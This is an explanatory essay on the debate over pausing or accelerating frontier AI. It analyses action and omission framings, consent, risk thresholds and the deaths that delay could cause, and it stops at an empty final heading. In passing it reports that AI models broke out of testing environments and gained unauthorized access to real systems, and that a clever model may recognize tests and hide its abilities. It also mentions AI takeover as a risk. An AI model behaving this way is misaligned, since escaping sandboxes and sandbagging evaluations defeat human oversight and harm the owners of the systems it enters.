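# Action and Inaction Framings in Arguments over Pausing or Accelerating AI

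## The dispute over pausing AI and the terms it turns on

The dispute over pausing AI is about how fast companies should develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and who should decide. Some participants want to prohibit the most advanced systems, some want companies to pause or slow down, and some want them to speed up. People who favor restraint cite the risk that humans will lose control of AI systems and possibly go extinct. Their opponents argue that restraint would delay or prevent cures and economic growth, and that the United States could lose its lead over China.

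Much of this dispute is about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, but part of it is about how to describe the choice. People who want a pause tend to describe continued building as something dangerous that companies are doing to everyone else, while people who oppose one tend to describe delay as a failure to save those whom AI would have helped. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used both descriptions in one sentence of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" and that building it too fast "is reckless". Ethicists and psychologists have long asked whether such descriptions reflect a real moral difference, and they have their own terms for discussing it.

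### How the dispute developed

The current argument dates from March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

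In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. On October 22, 2025, the institute that had organized the pause letter released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signers want to prohibit developing superintelligence.

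In 2026 the calls came from inside the AI companies. By late July, more than 1,200 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. On September 12 Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and by that evening the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

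President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI. Speaking to reporters in Ireland on September 13, he said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). The next day he called the warnings a hoax.

Amodei has since published a second essay with principles for legislation. One of them is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems take over building their own successors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

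### Five positions on the pace of AI

The positions below run from the most restrictive to the least.

- Ban superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, was among the signers in October 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The ban he endorsed has exit conditions: it would stay in force until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Ordinary AI tools fall outside it.
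- Pause. A pause is a halt, temporary or open-ended, to developing AI beyond some level of capability. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec research institute Mila, signed the six-month letter on March 29, 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The signers wanted laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If companies could not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.
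- Slow down, or "pacing". Pacing means continuing to develop frontier AI, but more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, its representative since September 12, 2026, states that it does not mean halting model training. Companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they had.
- Leave the pace to companies. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, answered Amodei on September 13, 2026. Any company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down, he wrote, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Sacks saw in the proposal an attempt by established companies to hobble newer rivals through regulation.
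- Accelerate. Acceleration covers both speeding AI development up and opposing measures that would slow it. Trump is its most powerful representative. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025 he called for removing "onerous regulations" that hold back American AI, in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The ordering is rougher than it looks because it combines how fast AI should advance with who should decide the speed. Sacks does not object to a company moving slowly, but he disagrees with Amodei about whether companies need rules, or each other's cooperation, to slow down.

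People also move between positions, or hold two at once. Bengio signed both the 2023 call for a pause and the 2025 call for a ban. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written by a signer of the ban statement, proposes a milder measure, a treaty in which the United States and China cap the electrical capacity of new data centers. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). Three months later, its chief executive distinguished pacing from halting. Even the Trump administration, which is committed to acceleration, used export-control law in June 2026 to take two of Anthropic's models out of use for some weeks, fearing that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

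The July statement used the word "pacing". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that its drafters gained support by avoiding "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". They also asked only for the means to slow down later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause.

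### The terms, with a vaccine as the example

Suppose a disease kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill 5 of every 10,000 children who receive it, and nobody can tell beforehand which children are at risk from either. The figures are invented, but psychologists have used cases much like this one in experiments.

Commission means bringing about an outcome by doing something, and omission means letting an outcome happen by not doing something one could have done. A parent who has a child vaccinated and loses the child to a side effect has contributed to the death by commission, while a parent who declines the vaccine and loses the child to the disease has contributed by omission. Although vaccination halves the risk of death, many people feel that the death by side effect would be worse to have on their conscience.

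Omission bias is judging a harm from acting as worse than an equal or greater harm from not acting, without a reason that justifies the difference. The last condition is the hardest to apply. A parent who refuses a vaccine because they distrust the figures has a reason, and so does one whose child is allergic to an ingredient. A person who believes that killing is morally worse than letting die may have one too, since many philosophers defend that belief, though many also reject it. Preferring the omission is therefore not enough to show bias. That also depends on the person's reasons and whether they hold up.

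The baseline is the course of events against which one counts an option's harms and benefits. If the baseline is a country without the vaccine, introducing it saves a net 5 lives per 10,000 children, with 10 fewer deaths from disease and 5 more from side effects. If the baseline is a country that already vaccinates everyone, withdrawing the vaccine causes a net 5 additional deaths per 10,000. If the baseline is a child who is healthy this morning, both choices look like losses, because the chance of death is 5 in 10,000 with the vaccine and 10 in 10,000 without it. The difference between the options is the same in every version, but the baseline changes which option seems to cause deaths, and that impression can strongly affect an argument.

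Status quo bias is preferring an option because it is the existing state of affairs, without a reason that justifies the preference. Suppose two neighboring countries have the same disease and the same vaccine, but one has vaccinated its children for decades and the other never has. If both health ministers refuse to change course and can offer only custom as a defense, at least one of them is making a mistake, because the vaccine's risks and benefits are the same in both countries. Difficulties in switching, such as training nurses or calming a suspicious public, would count as reasons not to switch.

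A framing effect is a change in people's choice or judgment caused by describing the same options differently. "Of 10,000 vaccinated children, 9,995 survive" and "of 10,000 vaccinated children, 5 die" report the same fact, so if more parents accept the vaccine after reading the first sentence, that is a framing effect. If an official tells parents only that the vaccine kills children and leaves out the disease, parents who refuse are responding to missing information, which is not a framing effect. Arguments about AI often differ in the facts they include, as when one speaker mentions only extinction and another mentions only cures.

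### Acting and changing

Omission bias concerns whether a person acts or refrains, while status quo bias concerns whether the world changes or stays as it was. These are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse because in daily life things mostly stay the same until somebody acts. A town with a marsh and a river can illustrate every combination of acting or refraining with change or no change.

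| | The existing state changes | The existing state continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone acts** | The town drains an old marsh to build houses. | The town builds a dam, and a rising river stays out of a valley that has always been dry. |
| **Someone refrains** | The town builds no dam, and the river floods the valley for the first time. | The town leaves the marsh alone. |

A town council might vote against draining the marsh because it is reluctant to act or because it wants to keep things as they are, and the vote alone doesn't show which. At the river, a councillor who is reluctant to act will leave the dam unbuilt, but one who wants to keep the valley as it is will build it.

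A case's column also depends on history. Had the river flooded that valley every spring for centuries, building the dam would count as a change, and the case would move one cell to the left. Its row would stay the same because the workers would pour the same concrete. Accusing someone of status quo bias therefore requires a view about what the existing state is.

### Where a pause belongs

From inside a laboratory, a pause looks like inaction, because engineers do not start the next training run and the public goes on using the models it has. The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" describes a pause as "merely a stepping back" from a race, to be followed by a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy what companies have already built. Described this way, a pause is an inaction, like a town leaving a marsh alone.

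A government would have to do a great deal to enforce a pause. Even the Continuations proposal for a US–China agreement, which is only for a slowdown, would require states to declare their largest data centers, account for advanced chips and admit inspectors on short notice. No such system exists, and companies have released stronger models year after year, so a pause looks like both an action and a change from the status quo. Soares seems to accept this. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he says that if experts disagreed about the safety of a bridge as widely as they disagree about AI, the bridge would close immediately. Closing a bridge that people use every day is also an action and a change, but few people would object to it for either reason.

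The dam can also be read another way. A government might halt AI development to keep something it already has, a world in which humans run their own affairs. Trump uses the same form of argument to support the opposite policy. In September he said that the United States leads China in AI and "I want to keep it that way", which makes racing ahead the way to preserve the present order.

A company could also stop alone, as Sacks invites any worried company to do. Its engineers would only be refraining from work, but the industry may still change a good deal, because less cautious rivals could take the lead. Experts raised this objection to Nolan about unilateral slowdowns.

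So a pause can go in any of the four cells, depending on whether the conduct in question is a company's or a government's and on what one takes the existing state to be. People who take it to be today's AI systems will see a pause as leaving things as they are, while those who take it to be the rate at which the systems have been improving will see an interruption. Pacing is even harder to classify, because engineers keep training models, the models keep improving, and only the speed changes.

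## Continued building described as a dangerous act

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives*, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

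The comparison with Russian roulette also describes some people putting everyone at risk, whereas a player of the real game loads one round into a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at his own head. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, wrote that even a safer kind of AI would amount to playing the game with humanity, "with a live round in almost every chamber". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the author of a standard AI textbook, said in February 2026 that private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly describes some people building AI and everyone bearing the result.

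Russell mainly criticized governments, which he accused of "a total dereliction of duty" for allowing this. In his account, the companies do wrong by acting and the governments by failing to act.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates of a pause rarely spell out every step behind these comparisons. The reasoning seems to run as follows.

1. Building frontier AI is something that identifiable people do.
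2. By building it, they expose everyone to a risk of death.
3. The people who bear this risk have not agreed to it.
4. Imposing a risk of death on people without their agreement is wrong unless the risk is very small.
5. Not building imposes no comparable wrong on anyone.

It follows that the builders should stop until they can show that the risk is very small, or until the people who bear it agree. The first four premises are enough to show that building is wrong. The fifth matters because stopping could also be wrong, and then somebody would have to weigh the two wrongs against each other.

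### Who does the building

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) presents the dangerous act as one person's choice. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, begins with a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives toward a bridge that has started to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 to many millions of customers, at some risk that the model would try to take control of the world from humans.

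Häggström notes three differences between the taxi driver's case and Altman's: nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asks. He thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The point about stakes is doubtful, though. Going from four people in a car to eight billion multiplies the lives at risk by two billion, but it can multiply the number of people who benefit by just as much. If GPT-5 is worth more than five minutes to the average person, Altman is offering a better ratio of benefit to risk than the driver did. Häggström could reply that extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

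Altman has described technology as though nobody made it. "Technology happens because it is possible," he said in 2019, a remark that Häggström compares with one by Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. But frontier models appear only after people order the chips, hire the researchers and approve the training run, and a handful of executives at each company can refuse. For those executives, the first premise is fairly secure. Russell thinks that each chief executive would like to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive. Häggström replies that such pressures, including the thought that someone else would build it anyway, may explain a behavior but do not automatically excuse it.

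The premise is harder to apply to an ordinary engineer, who contributes a small part of the work. Suppose that 10,000 people (an invented figure) build frontier AI and that their joint work has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 800 million, or 80,000 per worker if divided equally. But if a single engineer quit, the risk might barely fall, because a colleague would take over the task.

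The second way of counting is incomplete. When ten soldiers shoot a prisoner together, he would have died even if any one of them had not fired, yet the ten of them killed him, and each is responsible for knowingly taking part. By the same reasoning, AI engineers would be responsible for their share in a risky project, although most of them, unlike the soldiers, hope nobody will die. On this view, Coxon's appeal to his colleagues makes sense even if no single resignation would slow anything down.

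### Whether building puts everyone at risk

Häggström says it is possible to build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power, and that companies may do so soon. Unless they give it goals that match human values, he argues, it may develop other goals and put those ahead of human welfare. He considers the claim about timing the most open to reasonable debate.

Some of the strongest testimony comes from people building AI. After Coxon's posts, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Newport reprints both statements in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Amodei's estimate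 in 2023 was 10 to 25%, a range that includes the 17% chance of death in Russian roulette with one round in six chambers. In posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives soften their public wording and express more fear in private.

These figures are judgments, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against. Skeptics have long suspected that companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful. That motive is less plausible when a researcher resigns, and Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt.

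Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, are much more pessimistic than the insiders because they believe that nobody can control superintelligence even in principle. They argue that to control a system, people must be able to explain and predict its choices and verify both the explanations and the predictions. They say people cannot do this for a far more intelligent mind, since predicting what it will do would take equal intelligence. This argument shows at most that nobody could guarantee control. But Hunt and Yampolskiy treat catastrophe as nearly certain, a much stronger claim that they support mainly with the history of strong species crushing weak ones.

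Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, rejects the extinction scenario but still condemns the companies. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He worries about a narrow class of agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of most safeguards and leave running for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on these with almost no loss of revenue. Over the summer of 2026, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, so the danger is already partly visible. That danger would justify stopping this one line of work, but it falls well short of justifying a pause on frontier AI.

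Newport is also angry that engineers would build something they *believe* could kill everyone, which raises the question of whose beliefs determine a risk. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied this and thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead. Their report, dated 1946, called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so in one sense nobody was ever in danger, but Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know that. He sees the same pattern in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 after concluding that it was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and that the risks needed further research. If risk depends on the evidence available at the time, a run of harmless releases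 does not show that the earlier decisions were sound.

Someone who has looked at the evidence and finds the probability of disaster negligible will reject the argument at this point. Appeals to acts or consent wouldn't change that person's mind, because passengers have no complaint about a taxi driver who stays on the road.

### How small a risk would have to be

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker points out that everyone imposes some risk of death on others without asking. He notes that people who drive to work may run somebody over, people who talk to a neighbor may pass on the flu, and playing outside might even start a plague that ends humanity. He concludes that the mere fact that an act risks other people's deaths cannot settle whether it is wrong, and that "once you start arguing about which numbers to believe in you've acceded to consequentialism", the theory that only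 outcomes determine whether an act is right.

Häggström accepts the examples. Crossing a street, he writes, carries a nonzero chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He would not object to a taxi maneuver with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, or to an AI model with the same chance of ending civilization. So there must be a line somewhere between 10⁻³⁰ and 1%, and he tries to find it by calculating expected deaths. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone kills

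8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 people

on average, which he calls a lot of corpses for a single technical product. But he does not treat the result as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to conclusions that decision theorists have never agreed on.

If the calculation includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, the expected toll rises to 10 billion. Häggström now considers counting them an impractical detour, given that AI might kill the people alive today by 2030. Matthew Barnett, a prominent defender of acceleration, makes a familiar objection in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026) to the extraordinary moral weight that some thinkers give to human survival. Häggström's argument avoids this objection because it rests on the danger to people alive today.

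Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, calls the highest extinction probability a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI that person's "Faust parameter". He sets his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström declines to name his, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. He also warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If each new model carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th. If the danger instead depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether current safety methods work at all, surviving the early releases is some evidence that later ones are safe, and the total risk grows more slowly.

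Decker is wrong that having a threshold makes someone a consequentialist. A speed limit is a threshold, and a driver who breaks it cannot defend himself by proving that his trip was valuable. Decker is closer to right about where Aaronson's threshold comes from. Aaronson derives his 2% from the benefits he expects, so someone who expected larger benefits could accept a larger risk by the same method.

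The main difference between driving and building frontier AI is probably the size of the risk, if the insiders' estimates are anywhere near right. Nobody would be allowed to drive with a 10% chance of killing each pedestrian. Death is irreversible for a person hit by a car too, but other people can still punish the driver, compensate the family and lower the speed limit, and after an extinction nobody could do any of this. Drivers also impose similar risks on one another under rules that legislatures can change. Coal is a worse example for Decker's side, because smoke from a power plant harms people downwind who may gain little from the plant, and many people think burning coal is wrong for that reason. Imposing a risk isn't permissible just because a society tolerates it.

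Nobody can measure the risk from AI, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before deployment. Hunt and Yampolskiy also put the burden on developers, citing the precautionary principle, which calls for positive proof of safety before a new technology is used. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026), a paper on whether general intelligence helps a species survive, makes the same demand but states that it does not entail prohibition.

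Häggström argues that companies cannot currently prove their models safe by testing them. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, a sufficiently clever model may recognize a test and hide what it can do, and testers have to run the model inside the company before they know whether running it is safe. If he is right, requiring proof of safety amounts for now to requiring a halt, and a critic could fairly ask why pause advocates should not have to prove that a pause is safe too.

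### Consent

Häggström observes that Altman, unlike the taxi driver, who asked his passengers, asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. The signers of the 2023 pause letter had made the related complaint that such decisions should not belong to unelected technology leaders. A reader of Newport's post wrote, "I don't remember humanity voting and asking for our species to be erased."

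In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains a treatment and its risks and the patient may refuse. Häggström considers whether the same rule could govern large engineering projects and describes a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, a single refusal blocks any project that affects many people, and the technological progress that created so much wealth would stop. Without a veto, some people will bear the consequences without having agreed to them. Hansson thinks it is inappropriate to call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

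Häggström concludes that the medical idea does not fit, but he still thinks companies need collective consent with democratic legitimacy before they go ahead. That would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025, he found that neither condition had been met. He does not count Trump's 2024 victory as consent, although the administration favors acceleration, because AI risk was not the main issue and most of the world's population could not vote in that election. Häggström also thinks consent would be necessary even if nobody died, because the companies' plans, if successful, would disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society.

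Häggström returned to the subject in a 2026 post, *Full speed ahead!*, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom had likened developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent at all, although surgeons ask their patients for it. He admits here that a rule requiring every single person's consent would in effect ban the technology, and he concedes that this may go too far. He asks instead for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

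A majority vote would not answer Hansson's objection. If 70% of the world voted to build superintelligence, the other 30% would face the same danger as before and could not opt out. Häggström would have to defend the vote the way people defend taxes or a declaration of war, as a fair procedure that binds those who lose. Whether a majority may gamble with the minority's lives is a harder question than whether it may tax them. Since Häggström describes majority support as a minimum requirement, he could agree that some risks are too high even for a vote to authorize.

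Häggström's rule also makes not building the default. If 45% of people were in favor, 45% were against and the rest were undecided, nobody would build. An opponent could reverse the rule and require a solid majority for a worldwide ban. Häggström treats building and banning differently because he thinks building superintelligence would be the most momentous action in human history. One could add that waiting lets the world vote again later, though some people would die before then.

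Decker believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality if someone proposed it to them. Häggström expects that the average person would find the proposal absurd, but neither has asked people. Doctors presume consent when a patient arrives unconscious because the alternative is to do nothing while the patient dies. But people now alive can be asked, so predicting their answer is a poor substitute for asking.

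### Rights and totals

A consequentialist can grant that nobody agreed to the risk and still deny that this matters much. A commenter on *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, objected to the lack of consent, asking "Who gave AI labs the right to risk the lives of 8 billion people?" He granted that people alive today might have reason to accept some risk of extinction, but called it careless to impose the risk on humanity merely because one had personally judged it acceptable.

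Barnett replied that he understood why the question would trouble people who think causing harm is worse than allowing it, but he did not find that distinction very compelling, "especially in this context". He judges actions by their consequences. He argued that many of his relatives could be spared death or serious illness if AI speeds up medicine, and that most people have relatives in the same position. He does not support acceleration unconditionally. He wrote that it makes sense if the probability of catastrophe is low or if delay would do little to reduce it, so part of his disagreement is over the estimates of risk.

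He also answered that all moral decisions come down to what individuals personally find acceptable. This does not address the complaint. A surgeon has to judge for herself whether an operation is worthwhile, but her judgment does not give her permission to operate.

A defender of rights would say that this permission does not depend on whether an action saves more lives than it takes. The vaccine in the earlier example kills 5 children in 10,000 but prevents a disease that would kill 10. If health officials, confident in these figures, vaccinated children at school without telling anyone, they would save a net 5 lives per 10,000, but parents would still be entitled to be furious, even if their own children were unharmed. On this view, an AI company that expects to save more people than it kills is in the same position as the officials.

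Barnett could respond that consequentialists can condemn secret vaccination for its bad consequences, such as destroying trust in doctors. He could add that some countries make vaccines compulsory and that many people approve. But compulsory vaccination comes from a public law that voters can repeal, and the law often exempts children at special risk. That makes it acceptable to many people who would never tolerate secret vaccination, which is a point in favor of Häggström's move from individual to collective consent.

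Rights have limits, however. Most people who believe in them accept that officials may flood a farmer's field without his permission to save a city downstream. If AI would save billions of people now alive, its supporters can make the same argument for building it, and the debate returns to how many lives are at stake and how likely each outcome is. Respecting rights means a company must expect more good before it may impose the risk, but the amount of good still matters.

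The remaining premise is that not building wrongs nobody, or at least does not wrong anyone as seriously as building does. This is most plausible for a person like Coxon, who resigned and so withheld work that he did not owe to patients or anyone else. The same is largely true of a company that stops by its own choice. But most pause advocates want governments to make every company stop, and a government that did so would be preventing willing people from doing work that might have saved others. This objection is harder to dismiss given Russell's complaint that governments fail in their duty when they let companies endanger the public, because a patient may think they also fail in it when they keep him from getting a cure.

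## Delay described as a failure to save lives, or as a harm

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reprints the passage.

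Andreessen was making two claims. The weaker one is that delay forgoes benefits, so some people who would have lived if better AI had come sooner will die. The stronger one is that whoever enforces the delay harms those people, or even kills them. Someone can accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger. A family that spends its savings on a holiday and gives nothing to a malaria charity may well let a child die who could have been saved with the money, but hardly anyone would say that the family killed the child.

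### Who makes which claim

Amodei described the benefits behind the weaker claim in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He predicted that powerful AI could let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, enough to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and eliminate most cancer. He did not say that people who wanted to go slower were harming anyone, and by September 2026 he was asking for a slower pace himself.

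The journalist Kelsey Piper also combined the weaker claim with support for slowing down. In *The costs of caution* (2023), she wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all of them from causes that advanced enough medicine could prevent. She argued that AI able to do scientists' work would give medicine hundreds of millions of superhuman researchers, compared with today's tens of thousands of top researchers. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted development to slow down because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. One reader replied that he had thought about the question while his wife was dying and had also favored caution.

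Barnett has described delay both as a failure to save lives and as a harm. In one comment against a pause, he made only the weaker claim, that a cure for cancer arriving in 5 years rather than 15 would spare people ten years of avoidable deaths. He went further in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI discuss it. Commenting on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people now alive, he wrote that a pause would "likely cause grave harm" to billions of them by delaying medical progress.

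Barnett co-founded an AI company, Mechanize, and acknowledges that he stands to profit from acceleration. He says he was already arguing against pauses in 2023, before he planned to start a company. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI. These interests are a reason to check the numbers, but they don't make either man wrong.

Andreessen was writing about AI that was "prevented from existing", so he probably had in mind people who stop others from building it, the same people Barnett blames. Taken literally, though, his version covers far more people than Barnett's. An engineer who quits an AI company slows AI down a little, as does a pension fund that buys farmland instead of shares in a chipmaker, but nobody considers the fund's investment murder.

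### The medical and economic losses

Fortune (2023) responded to Andreessen's manifesto by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what he had to say about the lives that AI might end. Many advocates of restraint exempt ordinary AI tools. If hospitals could still use AI to read scans, and drug companies could still use it to predict protein shapes, a pause on frontier models might do patients little harm.

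Barnett disagrees. He expects AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He argues that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. No amount of extra medical research in 1925 would have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He also argues that people fear general-purpose agents for the same abilities that would make them so useful.

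If Barnett is right, a pause that removed the danger would also remove most of the cures. One of Piper's readers also doubted that the two can be separated neatly, writing that an AI as good at viral genomes as GPT-4 was at language would threaten civilization by itself. This weakens the hope of stopping the dangerous systems while keeping the medical ones, but it does not show that no useful line exists, since a tool that reads mammograms is plainly on the safe side.

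Barnett argues on economic grounds that pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Most other technologies came to depend on electricity. He cites simple growth models in which AI that can substitute for human labor multiplies the rate of economic growth by ten or more.

Suppose, more modestly, that AI raises the growth of the world economy from 3% a year to 20%. If the change comes a year late, output in every later year will be 1.03 ÷ 1.20, or about 86%, of what it would have been. This delay can correctly be described as a permanent loss of 14% of world output, which sounds enormous, or as the world reaching each level of wealth about ten months later, which sounds bearable.

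The timing of the boom also matters. Barnett's median date for world growth of 20 to 30% a year is around 2045, and a one-year pause in 2027 might not delay a 2045 boom by a whole year, because companies could keep building power plants and improving robots during the pause. He expects limits on chips to slow robotics too, but by less than they would slow language models.

Another of Piper's readers asked why companies that owned such systems would care for the poor and the sick. The reader wrote that many of the worst diseases already have cures, but people still die of them because they cannot pay. Economic growth has often made old treatments cheap enough for poor countries, so the objection does not cancel the benefit, but it is a good reason not to assume that AI would prevent every death it could.

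### Counting the deaths

Bostrom puts the number of deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is about 62 million a year. To estimate how many of these deaths a pause would be responsible for, in the sense of the weaker claim, one needs two more numbers:

deaths from delay = 62 million × *s* × *d*

Here *s* is the share of deaths that AI-made treatments would eventually prevent each year, and *d* is the number of years by which the pause delays those treatments. If a drug that saves a million people a year arrives a year late, a million people die who would have lived. The table gives the results for several values, assuming a one-year pause on models.

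| Share of deaths that AI would prevent (*s*) | Treatments 0.1 years late | Treatments half a year late | Treatments a full year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 million | 3.1 million | 6.2 million |
| 50% | 3.1 million | 15.5 million | 31 million |
| 90% | 5.6 million | 27.9 million | 55.8 million |

The largest figure is 90 times the smallest, so any single figure mostly reflects a guess about *s* and *d*. Even the smallest is roughly the number of people malaria kills in a year. The weaker claim is therefore hard to deny unless one thinks that AI will do almost nothing for medicine or that a pause would not delay treatments.

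"Prevent" here means "postpone", because a person whom AI saves from cancer will die of something else unless medicine can also stop aging. The formula counts a 30-year-old saved from leukemia, who may gain fifty years, the same as a 90-year-old saved from pneumonia, who may gain two.

The deaths would also not happen during the pause. Piper quotes a man who asked supporters of a moratorium to think of people with terminal illnesses who could not wait until Christmas. Those patients would almost certainly have died either way, because new drugs need long testing however quickly they are designed. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with generative AI, has been in clinical trials for years.

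Slow trials don't necessarily make a delay in AI less harmful. Suppose a model designs a drug in 2027 and testing and approval take eight years, so patients get the drug in 2035. If a pause moves the design to 2028, patients get it in 2036, which is still a delay of one year. Slow trials change which patients die for lack of the drug, but *d* stays the same.

A year's delay does little harm if laboratories already have more promising ideas than they can test, because a year of better models would mostly add to the backlog. Such a backlog will form if AI speeds up the early stages of research, such as proposing hypotheses, more than the later ones, such as testing and checking.

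Progress could still speed up, even with a longer queue of drugs to test, if better models help scientists decide what to test first. In the discussion under Piper's article, one commenter pointed to the COVID vaccines, which scientists designed very quickly but then had to test in people, manufacture and distribute. Another replied that advanced AI could speed up those steps too, by planning production in detail, training workers and perhaps finding reliable ways to check a drug without human trials. If so, better models would also shrink the bottleneck, and pausing them would do more harm.

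A backlog probably matters most for a short pause. Researchers would keep working through their existing ideas with their existing models and might hardly notice the first six months, but after ten years they would have exhausted both. So *d* is likely to be well below one for each of the first years of a pause and to approach one later, which means that the harm from a pause would grow faster than its length.

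### The precedent of drug approval

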